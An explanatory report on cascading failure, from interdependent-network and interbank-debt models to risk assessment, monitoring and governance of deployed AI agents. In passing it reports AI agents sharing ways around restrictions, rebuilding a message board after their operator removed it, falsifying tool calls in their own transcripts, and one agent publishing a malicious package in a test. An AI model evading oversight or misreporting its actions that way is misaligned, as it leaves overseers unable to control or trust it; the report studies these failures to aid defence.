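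In the model, each node in network A and its one partner in network B depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. Suppose network A is a power grid and network B is a communication network of computers. When some power stations fail, their partner computers fail too. Other stations lose their connection to the main grid and shut down, so their partner computers also fail. These failures cut more computers off from the main communication network, and the stations that depend on those computers fail in turn. The cascade continues until no more nodes fail or none are left.

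Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, and P the share still working at the end. If links are random and nodes have k neighbours on average, a single network obeys

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

The term in brackets is the probability that a surviving node has at least one link to the main cluster. In a pair of networks, the node needs such a link in its own network and its partner needs one in the other, so the term is squared:

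P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

Squaring the term more than doubles the share of nodes that must survive the initial failure. A single network falls apart when this share, p, drops below 1/k, and a pair when it drops below about 2.46/k. If nodes have four neighbours on average, the single network needs 25% of its nodes to survive, and the pair needs about 61%.

| Survive the initial failure | Still working, one network | Still working, interdependent pair |
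|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | None |
| 30% | 9% | None |
| 24% | None | None |

The single network shrinks gradually to nothing, so its operators would see it getting worse. In the pair, about 31% of the nodes still work just above the critical point, but none work just below it. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a later review, treats this abrupt collapse as the distinguishing feature of interdependent networks.

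The collapse can also look as if it is ending. If 60% of nodes survive the initial failure, the share still working falls to 53% after the first round of disconnections, then to 43%, 39% and 36%. The losses shrink from the third round until the eighth, when only 1.4% of all nodes stop working. They then grow again until no working nodes are left. An operator who waited to see whether the losses were slowing would be reassured shortly before they sped up.

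Hubs, the nodes with many links, help keep a single network connected when nodes fail at random. They give less protection in a pair of interdependent networks, because a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links, and the hub fails when that node is cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links per node, pairs of networks were easier to break when links were spread more unequally among the nodes.

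The assumptions are severe. Every node has exactly one partner and stops working as soon as that partner fails, every node outside the main cluster stops, and nobody repairs anything during the cascade. Real hospitals have generators, and a small town can sometimes run on its own power station. The figure of 61% is therefore not an estimate for any real infrastructure. But mutual dependence can also turn a gradual decline into a sudden one in real systems, and fallbacks are valuable because they let a node keep working without its partner.

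### Debts that pass on a loss

Financial cascades are easier to model because a debt has a definite size. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, asked how much each firm can pay when firms owe each other money and some cannot pay in full.

Their rule is that each firm pays what it owes or, if it cannot, everything it has:

payment = min(debts, own assets + payments received)

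If a firm has several creditors and cannot pay in full, they share its payment in proportion to what it owes them.

Suppose company A owes B €100,000, and B owes C €90,000. A has assets of €100,000, and B has €20,000 besides what A owes it. Normally A pays in full, B pays C, and B has €30,000 left. But suppose that before A pays, its agent mistakenly sends €40,000 to a stranger, and nobody can recover it.

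| Company | Own assets | Receives | Owes | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €60,000 | Nothing | €100,000 | €60,000 |
| B | €20,000 | €60,000 | €90,000 | €80,000 |
| C | Not needed here | €80,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

C loses €10,000, although it had no dealings with A and may not know that A uses an agent. B absorbs the other €30,000, which is all it would have had left. If the agent had lost €30,000 or less, C would have received its money in full. A link in this model can stop a loss or pass it on, depending on the buffer of the firm in the middle.

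The calculation is simple because the debts run in one direction. If they form a circle, each payment depends on the others. Suppose A owes B €100,000, B owes A €60,000, and each has €20,000 in cash. In the solution, B pays its €60,000 in full and A pays €80,000, which is its cash plus what it receives from B. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and, under mild conditions, that there is only one. They also gave an efficient method for finding it in a system with many firms.

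In the example with three companies, B's owners and C together lose €40,000, the amount the agent sent away, so the debts spread the loss without enlarging it. In real failures, the total loss is larger. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2016), a survey of the field, points out that the original model leaves out bankruptcy costs, which can greatly amplify a default. If B's insolvency consumes €15,000 in legal fees, C receives €65,000 and loses €25,000.

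The model also assumes that everyone settles at the same moment, so it cannot represent the effects of fear. In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Glasserman and Young describe how the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 brought down a money-market fund that held its debt. Investors then pulled money out of other such funds, including some that had no dealings with Lehman. Later versions of the model can represent such a crisis of confidence by letting doubts about one firm lower the value of other firms' debts.

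### Connections that absorb shocks

Adding more debts between banks may make a financial system safer, because debts can spread a loss across many banks as well as transmit it. Allen and Gale showed this in 2000 with a model of four banks. If every bank had deposits with every other, each took a small loss and none failed, but if each had deposits with only a few, one failure could bring down its neighbours. Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, extended the analysis to large networks and found a "robust-yet-fragile" tendency, meaning that contagion may be unlikely but can be extremely widespread when it occurs.

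The mechanism is close to Watts's, with the threshold replaced by a bank's capital buffer, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. In Gai and Kapadia's 2008 draft, each bank spreads its lending evenly over its borrowers and recovers nothing from one that defaults. Suppose a bank has lent €20 million to other banks and has a buffer of €4 million. If it has four borrowers, one default costs it €5 million and it fails. If it has eight, one default costs €2.5 million and it survives, but two cost €5 million and it fails. More links protect the bank from the first default but make it more likely to be exposed to a second if other banks start to fail.

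*Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion* (2011) reviews simulations of this model with 10,000 banks. Contagion happened only within a certain range of connectivity, as in Watts's model. Near the top of that range it was very rare, but it shut down the whole system when it happened. Larger buffers made contagion less likely. *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks* (2011) adds that networks with the same average number of links can amplify a shock by very different amounts.

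Another reason to connect networks is that one under strain can pass some of its load to a neighbour, as power grids do. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled this with two networks of 2,000 nodes. When a node's load reaches its capacity, the node fails and passes one unit of load to each neighbour, which may then fail too. Every node had three links in its own network, and the researchers varied the probability that it also had a link to the other network.

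Each network was safest with a moderate number of links to its neighbour. As the probability that a node had an outside link rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the chance of a cascade through more than half of a network fell by 70%, because the neighbour usually absorbed the excess load. With still more links, the chance rose again, because load came back more easily and the neighbour's own cascades spilled over.

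That level of connection is safest only against the largest cascades in a single network. As the networks grew more connected, small cascades became steadily more frequent and the largest cascades across both networks became bigger. The largest cascades grew mostly because each new link in the model raises the load that its nodes can hold, which leaves more load to release when they fail. When the researchers moved existing links instead of adding new ones, the largest cascades across the pair hardly grew. The safest level can also differ between the two networks. When one had three internal links per node and the other had four, the smaller-capacity network was safest with outside links on about 5% of its nodes, and the larger-capacity network with outside links on about 30%.

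Brummitt and colleagues also simulated two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight connections between them. Adding another eight connections further reduced the largest cascades within a grid. Their model ignores the physical laws that govern how electricity flows, so the grids' owners cannot use it to decide how many lines to build.

The models differ on the effect of adding connections, largely because their links represent different things. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, a link between the networks is a dependency, so each added link is another way to fail. In Brummitt and colleagues' model, a link between networks is an outlet for excess load. In Gai and Kapadia's model, extra links divide a fixed amount of lending among more borrowers. If a bakery's agent can use either of two invoice-reading services, the second service is an outlet.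 If the agent needs both to pay a bill, the second service is a dependency that makes the bakery more fragile. The number of connections is the same in both cases.

### What happened with real banks

When researchers apply such models to real data on what banks owe each other, they typically find little contagion through those debts, according to the review *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025). In *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, Glasserman and Young likewise estimate that interconnections add little to expected losses unless banks differ substantially in size.

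Models of debts between banks may not account for the 2008 banking crisis because much of the damage spread in other ways. Glasserman and Young's 2016 survey describes a week in August 2007 when many hedge funds that traded by algorithm lost heavily. A few funds probably had to raise cash after losses elsewhere and sold shares. Other funds followed similar strategies and held similar shares, so they lost money too. The funds didn't owe each other anything, so a model of their debts would have shown no danger.

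The case of the insurer AIG shows that losses can occur before anyone defaults. AIG had guaranteed pools of mortgages for several large banks. In many cases the pools never lost enough to trigger a payout, but as payouts became more likely, the banks demanded collateral. Those demands caused AIG to collapse, and the US government stepped in partly to keep the losses from spreading to the banks. Neither the Federal Reserve nor the Treasury had a complete picture of whom AIG owed.

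These cases suggest that even if a model based on the messages between agents predicts no cascade, the agents may still fail together because they react alike to the same news or use the same faulty tool. The models are also hard to check. Watts noted in 2002 that there were too few data on the sizes of real cascades to tell which systems have cascades of many sizes and which have all-or-nothing cascades. Glasserman and Young's survey found no compelling link between the usual measures of network structure and the stability of actual financial systems.

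### What the models need before they can describe AI agents

| Model | What it requires | What is available for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Who listens to whom, and how many wrong neighbours it takes to mislead an agent | Tests of whether an agent adopts unsafe work, such as RogueHandoff-20, with one handover per test |
| Interdependent networks | Which agents and services cannot work without each other | Some companies' lists of their own suppliers |
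| Payment clearing | Debts, assets, and the money an agent's error could cost | Debts and assets from company accounts, but few figures on agents' losses |

The payment model is the closest to usable. B and C are affected in the same way whether a person or an agent sent A's money away, so the existing method would work once someone had estimated the size of the error. But it covers only money, so it cannot represent stolen customer data, a corrupted supplier list or a hospital that has lost its appointment system.

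The other two models need a map of links, and an agent's links are hard to list. When one bank lends to another, even overnight, both record the loan, but an agent may choose a tool or pass a job to another agent mid-run without anyone recording the new link. Some links come to light only afterwards. Wu and colleagues cite a reconstruction of a public wiki's history that found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents were exchanging answers and ways around restrictions. Even a complete record of the posts would not be enough to determine which links to draw, because the agents could have learned of the wiki from each other or found it independently.

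Incomplete information about a network can still be useful. Glasserman and Young's survey covers measures of how contagious or vulnerable a bank is that can be calculated from facts about that bank alone, such as its size, its borrowing and its exposure to others. Similar measures might work for agents. For example, a bakery that uses an agent cannot see the whole network, but it knows how much money the agent can move in an hour and how many outside parties can write to the files the agent reads.

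Measuring agents' thresholds would require new experiments. A researcher could have an agent ask ten others the price of flour, have one of them give a wrong figure, then two, then three, and record when the agent accepts it. Repeating this with twenty others would show whether the agent responds to the share of wrong neighbours, as in Watts's model, or to their number. Extra neighbours protect an agent that responds to the share, but they endanger one that gives in after two wrong answers, however many right ones it has heard. The researcher would also have to define failure, because an agent can finish its task correctly but break a rule on the way, whereas in the models a node either works or has failed.

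Agents also adapt, and this is probably the hardest problem. Gai and Kapadia justify a fixed network in their draft by arguing that a banking crisis moves too fast for banks to change whom they lend to, but agents can react during a cascade. If an invoice-reading service fails, an agent may find another in seconds, which would stop the failure from spreading. But if thousands of agents switch to the same replacement, they may overload it and cause a new failure. Agents can also restore links that people have cut, as OpenAI's did when they set up a new message board days after the company had rebuilt the old one's host. Researchers have begun to study networks that change during a cascade, for example in *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks*, but they use simple rules for how nodes rewire, not language models.

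Work on agents from 2025 and 2026 has supplied some of the missing parts. Wu and colleagues tested adoption and communication between agents separately. The *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulations combined the two, but modelled spread as a disease rather than a threshold process. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) represented 17 hypothetical agents at a financial institution as a network of one-way dependencies. When one agent failed validation, the method blocked the six that relied on it directly or indirectly and left the other ten running. The size of that cascade follows from the rule that every dependent agent must stop. Measuring how many of the six would actually have failed would require running them in a test environment with the failed agent's output.

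## How agent deployments are assessed for cascading failure

Assessors of a single organisation's agents can get details that nobody has for a whole economy, such as which agent sends data to which, what each may do without approval, and what staff do when the system stops. Some methods for using these details come from decades of work on aircraft and nuclear plants, while others are new and specific to AI agents.

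Suppose a hospital plans to use three agents. The ordering agent reads doctors' notes and orders scans and medicines. The scheduling agent receives the scan orders and books machines, staff and patients. The billing agent receives the bookings, asks each patient's insurer for approval, and reports the insurer's decision to the scheduling agent. Before switching the agents on, the hospital wants to know how a fault in one could cause patients to miss treatment.

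### Risk lists

An assessor can start by comparing a description of the system with a published list of risks, noting which risks apply and which controls the list suggests. One such list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, includes cascading failure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) mentions two of the controls OWASP recommends for it: a limit on how much of the system a fault can affect, and an automatic rule check before every sensitive tool call. The hospital could, for example, stop the scheduling agent from moving more than 20 appointments an hour without a person's approval.

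The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, from *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), gives the list more structure. It defines each risk by where it arises, how the system fails and what harm results. The failure may lie in the agent itself, in manipulation by an outsider, or in a faulty tool. One entry for the hospital might be that the scheduling agent endangers patients by mistakenly cancelling appointments, which is an agent failure in managing data.

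Khoo and colleagues' framework mentions cascading failure only under "misrepresentation", where inaccurate information goes uncorrected and leads to further errors. It has no obvious place for a cascade in which all the information is correct but arrives too late. They also suggest keeping only risks that research or case studies support, which keeps the list manageable but could exclude a kind of cascade that has not happened yet.

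Listing a risk does not show whether the hospital has it. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, which presents their auditing firm's own method, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) report that at least 74 classifications of AI risk exist and that almost all only list risks. They show how to turn one listed risk, the leaking of personal data, into a test. In published benchmark results, an early GPT-4 model revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when its context contained no example of a leak, 51% with one example and 84% with three. They grade the model on its worst result, because the 45% average would hide how easily its safeguard failed. However, this tests one model in isolation.

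Wang and colleagues built tests for cascading failure and ran eight on each of four example multi-agent systems. Three systems failed all eight, and the fourth passed two. Across 300 automatically generated systems, the average pass rate for all system-level risks was 1.3%. Tests that nearly every system fails are little help in choosing between two designs. The tests also rely on a language model to judge the results, and its accuracy still needs study.

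### Failure-mode tables and fault trees

A failure-mode table starts from a list of the system's parts. For each part, the assessor writes down how it could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. Many versions score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores to rank the failures. With invented scores, part of the hospital's table might look like this:

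| Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering agent orders the wrong scan | Patient needs a second scan | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |
| Scheduling agent double-books a scanner | Patient waits an hour | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 |
| Billing agent loses an approval | Scan is postponed | 5 | 4 | 7 | 140 |

The table draws attention to a billing fault that doctors might have overlooked. But multiplying the scores can mislead, because a fatal failure that is rare and easy to notice might score only 10 × 1 × 2 = 20, below the double-booking. The table also lists each failure separately, so it tends to miss harm that occurs only when two failures combine.

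A fault tree works backwards from an outcome, such as an urgent patient not getting a scan in time, to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose this happens if the ordering agent drops the order, or if the scheduling agent books the scan too late and a nightly check misses the mistake. If the ordering agent drops 0.1% of orders, the scheduling agent books 1% of scans too late, and the check misses 5% of late bookings, the total risk is about 0.1% + (1% × 5%) = 0.15%. Dropped orders account for two-thirds of that risk, so the hospital should address them first.

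As with the bakery's payment checks, this estimate would be too low if the agent and the check shared blind spots. If both run on the same model and the check misses half of the late bookings, the risk rises to 0.6%. An assessor can add the shared model to the tree as a common cause, but only if they know about it. Listing every possible failure is also hard, because agents choose their own next steps.

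### Unsafe control when every part works

Some accidents happen although no part has failed. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, to find them. The assessor first names the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. Each control action in the diagram can be unsafe in four ways:

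- nobody takes it when it is needed
- someone takes it when it is dangerous
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long

Finally, the assessor works out how each unsafe action could come about.

In the hospital, one control action is releasing a booked slot. Suppose the scheduling agent moves a routine patient to make room for an urgent one. The insurer's approval covered only the original date, so the billing agent requests a new approval, which takes three days. The scheduling agent must release any slot that has gone two days without approval, so it releases this one and books another date, which needs another approval. The cycle repeats and the patient never gets a scan, although both agents follow their rules and all the data are correct.

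If a scheduling agent releases a slot too early, a failure-mode table would not include the problem, because no component has failed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) could find it, because the method considers the effects of actions taken at the wrong time. The analysis would add a rule that the agent must not release a slot while an approval request is open.

STPA does not estimate how often such a loop would occur, and it depends on a complete diagram. If the billing agent can also change bookings through a shared calendar and nobody has drawn that link, the analysis will miss it. There is little evidence on how well STPA works for AI agents. Casper and Mindermann note that structured techniques from fields such as nuclear safety and flight control are not yet widely used in AI risk assessment.

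### Scoring how far a fault travels

A dependency graph records which agents use the output of which others. In the method of Narayanan and Nagaraj, designed for financial institutions, each agent first gets a score for its own risk:

own risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The tools score adds 0.5 for each tool that only reads internal data and up to 5 for each tool that takes an irreversible action. Its maximum is 20, so an agent cannot reach a higher risk tier just by having many harmless tools.

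The assessor then tests every agent, works down the graph from the agents that depend on no others, and blocks every agent downstream of a failed one. A second score shows how heavily the failure affects each agent:

total = own risk + 15 × (failed agents upstream) + 5 × (blocked agents upstream)

Suppose the hospital's ordering agent fails its test. Leaving out the billing agent's reports back to scheduling for the moment, and with invented inputs, the scores are:

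| Agent | Impact | Autonomy | Tools | Own risk | Status | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 8 | 4 | 10 | 23.2 | Failed | 23.2 |
| Scheduling | 6 | 4 | 5 | 16.4 | Blocked | 31.4 |
| Billing | 6 | 3 | 10 | 14.8 | Blocked | 34.8 |

The billing agent has the highest total because it is furthest downstream. The total measures how many failed and blocked agents lie upstream, not how much harm will follow. For example, a late bill matters less to a patient than a missed scan. The researchers chose the weights of 15 and 5 themselves, but the weights do not affect which agents are blocked.

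The graph must contain no loops, but the hospital has one because scheduling and billing each use the other's output. Narayanan and Nagaraj remove such loops by drawing a separate copy of each agent for every pass around the loop, up to a fixed limit. Even then, the method would miss the endless rebooking, because both agents would pass their tests. Blocking would also stop the scheduling agent from managing appointments that were already correct, so the hospital would need staff ready to take over.

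The only validation is the 17-agent simulation mentioned earlier. It ran no live models, so it cannot show whether the blocked agents would have gone wrong.

### Simulation and staged trials

A simulation runs the real agents in an artificial hospital, with invented patients and insurers that respond to what the agents do. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes simulation as the main method of testing before deployment. The models, prompts, tools, message system and safeguards should match those the hospital will use. Even rewording a prompt can change how the agents behave together, so a change to one agent may require running the simulation again.

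The assessor runs each scenario many times, because the agents don't always behave the same way, and then makes conditions harder, for example by taking the insurer's system down for a day or making one agent produce wrong dates. The assessor records how often failures occur and how they spread.

Simulation can reveal misunderstandings that nobody thought to list. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of danger but still fragile. Another agent takes this to mean repaired and tells the public to use power normally. The surge causes a second blackout. In the hospital, the ordering agent could take "cleared" to mean that a patient is fit for a scan, while the billing agent takes it to mean that the scan is paid for.

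Simulations leave things out, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate they produce by a safety factor:

expected real failure rate = p × n

Here p is the failure rate in the simulation, and n is larger the less the assessor trusts the simulation. If 0.2% of simulated bookings go wrong and n is 5, the hospital should plan for 1%. The assessor chooses n by judgement, and Reid and colleagues do not test the formula against real failure rates.

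The formula is also unreliable when the simulation produces no failures, because it then gives zero whatever the multiplier. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, the true rate in the simulation could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Using that upper limit for p, with n still at 5, gives 1.5%.

Reid and colleagues recommend starting with simple simulations, then moving to a realistic but isolated test system, a limited pilot, and full use with monitoring. The hospital's pilot might cover one scanner, with staff approving every booking. Reid and colleagues warn that this supervision can hide coordination problems that appear once staff step back. A pilot is also too small to show rare failures. If a serious cascade occurs once in 10,000 bookings, a pilot of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including one.

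### Monitoring how agents interact

Once the agents are in use, a monitor can check each message for errors or forbidden content. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-evolution*, argue that the pattern of messages changes earlier, while each one still looks normal. Their method converts every message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also calculates the strength of each link between agents, mainly from how closely one agent's message matches the other's previous one. For each link from agent i to agent j, it then computes a curvature:

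κ = 1 − W/d

Here d is the number of steps between agents i and j in the network. W is the average number of steps between the agents that i sends to and the agents that j sends to, when they are paired to make that average as small as possible.

Suppose the ordering agent sends only to scheduling, and scheduling sends only to billing. Scheduling and billing are one step apart, so W is 1 and the curvature of the link from ordering to scheduling is 0. If the ordering agent starts sending half its messages directly to billing, W falls to 0.5 and the curvature rises to 0.5. High curvature means that two agents send to the same recipients, as in an echo chamber. If those messages go instead to a pharmacy system with no other links, W is 2 and the curvature is −1. Negative curvature marks a bottleneck, a link that joins otherwise separate parts of the network.

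A model trained on normal runs predicts the next round's messages and curvatures. The monitor raises an alarm when the predictions are too far off:

alarm score = sum of (message errors)² + λ × sum of curvature errors

The constant λ sets how much the curvature counts. Luo and colleagues tested the method on about 4,000 simulated runs, half of them normal, with 12 to 15 agents in each. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 0.5. "Induced" failures came from an agent that the researchers had manipulated, and "natural" ones came from stresses such as delays and limited memory.

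| Monitor | Accuracy, induced | Accuracy, natural | Warning, induced | Warning, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message content only | 0.71 | 0.62 | 5.8 rounds | 0.4 rounds |
| Curvature only | 0.77 | 0.69 | 7.4 rounds | 1.2 rounds |
| Standard graph model | 0.75 | 0.77 | 7.2 rounds | 2.6 rounds |
| Combined method | 0.88 | 0.83 | 10.2 rounds | 3.4 rounds |

The warning times count only alarms after the trouble began, so a monitor that sounded constantly would get the best possible warning time. False alarms are therefore just as important. On normal periods chosen for their high curvature, the combined method gave false alarms 7% of the time, compared with 32% for curvature alone. If the hospital had 1,000 such periods a day, the combined method would give staff about 70 false alarms.

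In Luo and colleagues' tests, removing curvature reduced accuracy most, from 0.88 to 0.75, while removing the coupling between messages and curvature reduced it least, to 0.81. These results do not support their claim that the advantage comes mainly from modelling the two together. They also acknowledge that the simulated runs may not capture the delays and human involvement of real systems. If agents exchange messages every two seconds, a ten-round warning leaves staff only 20 seconds to react, so the alarm would have to pause the agents automatically.

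### What is missing for downstream effects

These methods mostly cover only the hospital's own systems. A postponed scan can delay a cancer diagnosis or send a patient to another hospital, and the agents' logs would record neither. Such downstream effects are hard to estimate with confidence because they are spread out and take many forms. Casper and Mindermann describe the assessment of these effects as "greatly under-emphasized in current research" and call for more evidence on how agents' failures reach people who have nothing to do with the agents.

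They want evidence including trials with real users, data on how people use AI, and analysis of incidents. Trials could start small and expand, as in drug testing. The hospital could introduce the agents in some departments first and compare waiting times and missed diagnoses there with those in the others. The comparison would not capture the effect on a neighbouring hospital unless the two hospitals shared their data.

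### Whether any method has predicted a failure

No published work on these methods appears to show one predicting a particular cascade among agents in real use before it happened. Luo and colleagues produced their warnings in simulations, and Narayanan and Nagaraj chose which agent would fail. Wang and colleagues came closest by finding weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in example systems, but they did not track any of those systems in real use. Fault trees and failure-mode tables have a long record in other industries, mostly with parts whose failure rates engineers can measure.

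Harm does sometimes show early signs. Casper and Mindermann cite an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT forum that found a sharp rise in talk of emotional dependence almost six months before journalists reported it. However, that analysis detected a content harm that was already under way. A warning also helps only if someone stops the agents, which nobody did after OpenAI's alert two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

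The lack of successful predictions doesn't prove that the methods fail. If the hospital changes its rule about releasing slots because of STPA, the endless rebooking never happens and there is nothing to count as a success. Researchers could compare the methods more fairly by planting known faults in a copy of the hospital's system and having separate teams look for them, each using one method. They would then count the faults each team found, its false alarms and the hours it spent. Until someone does this, an assessment is better evidence of particular weaknesses than of overall safety.

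### Testing agents separately or together

Testing each agent separately is cheap, but it cannot reveal the endless rebooking, which needs two agents. Reid and colleagues make the general point that a group of safe agents is not necessarily a safe group. Testing whole systems, however, quickly becomes impractical. Suppose each agent has 20 situations worth testing:

| What the hospital tests | Tests for 3 agents | Tests for 12 agents |
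|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 60 | 240 |
| Every pair of agents | 1,200 | 26,400 |
| Every combination of all agents | 8,000 | About 4 million billion |

Each of these runs needs repeating because the agents' behaviour varies, but the hospital does not need to test every combination. Testing only the two pairs that exchange data takes 800 runs, which could reveal the endless rebooking if they include a moved appointment and simulate enough days. Full-system runs can then focus on the few sequences that could seriously injure a patient, which STPA and the dependency graph can help identify. This would still miss some failures that need three agents and an unusual combination of events, so the limits on what each agent may do remain necessary.

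Single-agent tests are still worth doing first. They catch simple faults with little effort, and without them the hospital could not tell whether a failure in a joint test came from one agent or from the interaction between agents. Joint tests may need the suppliers' cooperation. Casper and Mindermann note in their report that commercial secrecy can complicate tests between different companies' agents. If the hospital buys its agents from three suppliers, it has the most leverage before signing the contracts, when it can make access to a shared test system a condition of purchase.

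## Rules, liability and oversight for AI agents

A hospital can make joint tests a condition of its contracts with suppliers, but it has no contract with the personal agent a patient uses to book an appointment, or with the other agents that agent deals with. Rules for agents therefore depend heavily on who is able to act. A rule that works well inside one organisation may have no effect on a cascade that has reached another company or country.

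### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues define their three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | Example | Basis for trust | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | A bakery's payment and stock agents | The bakery knows where each agent came from | The bakery alone |
| Federated: several organisations share rules | Bakeries' and mills' agents on one ordering platform | The platform vouches for its members | Each member, and whoever runs the platform |
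| Open: no common governance | The bakery's agent buying from a stranger's agent online | Verification, or no trust at all | Each organisation for its own agents, and otherwise only many parties together |

Each tier has the risks of the one before it, plus new ones. An agent's tier depends on where the organisation lets it operate, not on how advanced it is. The bakery could keep its stock agent in the first tier and let its purchasing agent work in the third. But if the purchasing agent writes to records that the stock agent reads, a stranger's false price can reach both.

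Reid and colleagues intend their tiers to show deployers which controls they can apply alone and to show policymakers which risks nobody can currently control, but they do not recommend laws.

### Human approval

A deployer can require approval of its own agents' actions without anyone else's consent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Using the same agent, the bookkeeper could be an approver for payments to new suppliers and an observer for the weekly flour bill.

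Chinese policy takes a similar approach. On 8 May 2026 three government bodies issued the Implementation Opinions on agents, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The Opinions distinguish between decisions only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take alone. A more specific industry guide, published in June, requires people to review high-risk operations, including all operations on money in financial services, according to Cao and Xiang's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026).

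Human approval stops working when reviewers cannot keep up. Suppose a company's 20 agents each ask for approval 40 times an hour. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, one person can handle 120 of the 800 hourly requests, so the company needs seven reviewers. If it employs only one, that person has 4.5 seconds for each request. Even reviewers with enough time may start to approve whatever the system suggests, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. A company can reduce both problems by reserving approval for the few actions that are hard to undo and having ordinary code enforce limits on the rest.

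Human approval can stop a cascade before it leaves the organisation. If Anthropic's test had required a person to approve the malicious package before Claude Mythos 5 published it, the package would probably not have reached 15 outside systems. Approval works less well against harm that starts elsewhere. In Mohanty's example of the three bank agents, a person reviewing the loans would have seen a valid identity check for every invented customer.

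### Records of what agents did

A useful record shows which agent acted, for whom, with what permission, on what input and with what result. Reid and colleagues use "attribution" to mean tracing an outcome to those responsible. Attribution mostly requires good logs when there is a single agent, but with several agents, investigators may have to reconstruct a chain of actions from separate logs. Some of these multi-agent failures, such as the hospital's endless rebooking, have no single faulty step.

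Software outside the agent's control has to record what the agent does. In the July 2026 incident, some agents falsified tool calls in their own transcripts. The Implementation Opinions suggest recording agents' behaviour in key applications on a blockchain, a shared ledger that makes later changes easy to detect. But a blockchain would not reveal that an entry was false when the agent first made it.

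Records are harder to use across organisations. Suppose a fraudster's account number passes from one bakery's agent to a shared supplier list and then to a second bakery. The first bakery's log shows an edit, the platform's shows a new version of the list, and the second bakery's shows a payment. Investigators can connect the three quickly if all three entries carry the same transaction number. Otherwise they have to compare times and amounts, and each company may refuse to share its log because it contains customers' data.

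Records can shorten a cascade, though they do not stop it, by helping people trace the failure faster. An affected agent then has less time to affect others, provided that whoever reads the records can also act on them.

### Agent identity and shared rules

In the second tier, the members of a shared system need to know whose agent they are dealing with. A company can start thousands of copies of an agent in the morning and delete them by evening, so naming each copy helps little unless the name can be traced to a person or company responsible for it. Reid and colleagues point out that the usual deterrents, such as dismissal and liability, do not work on agents themselves. They also say that when an agent creates other agents, it should generally pass on only part of its own permissions.

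China has gone furthest in writing standards for this. In June 2026 it published seven national standards on connecting agents (GB/Z 185—2026), covering identity codes, identity management, how agents find and describe one another, and how they call tools. Under these standards, an agent has an identity code, an account and credentials that other systems can check (Zhu, 2026, *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*). The GB/Z prefix marks them as guidance, so companies don't have to follow them. By late July the standards body had issued the first identity-code nodes, but standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them were still to come (Zhou, 2026, *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新*).

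An identity check establishes who is responsible for an agent, but not whether the agent is behaving safely. In the Drift theft, for example, the requests that took data from Salesforce accounts carried valid tokens. Identity is more useful when someone can revoke it, because every system that checks the register can then refuse the agent immediately.

How much such a scheme achieves depends on how many agents it covers. Suppose each affected agent would affect R others, and a share c of all agents belong to a scheme that fully protects them. If agents deal with one another at random, the number affected falls to R × (1 − c). Contagion can no longer grow once

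c > 1 − 1/R

For R = 1.6, the scheme has to cover more than 37.5% of agents, and for R = 4, more than 75%. If its protection works only 80% of the time, the threshold for R = 1.6 rises to about 47%. The calculation is optimistic, because agents outside the scheme may deal mostly with each other. An outbreak could continue among them, and they could keep sending false information to members.

Voluntary schemes also have trouble getting their members to comply. In November 2026, 20 Chinese organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a self-discipline convention on agents, according to Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). The convention is not binding. DoNews' *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026) suggests judging it by whether users know what they have authorised, and whether companies keep records and can find and stop a faulty operation.

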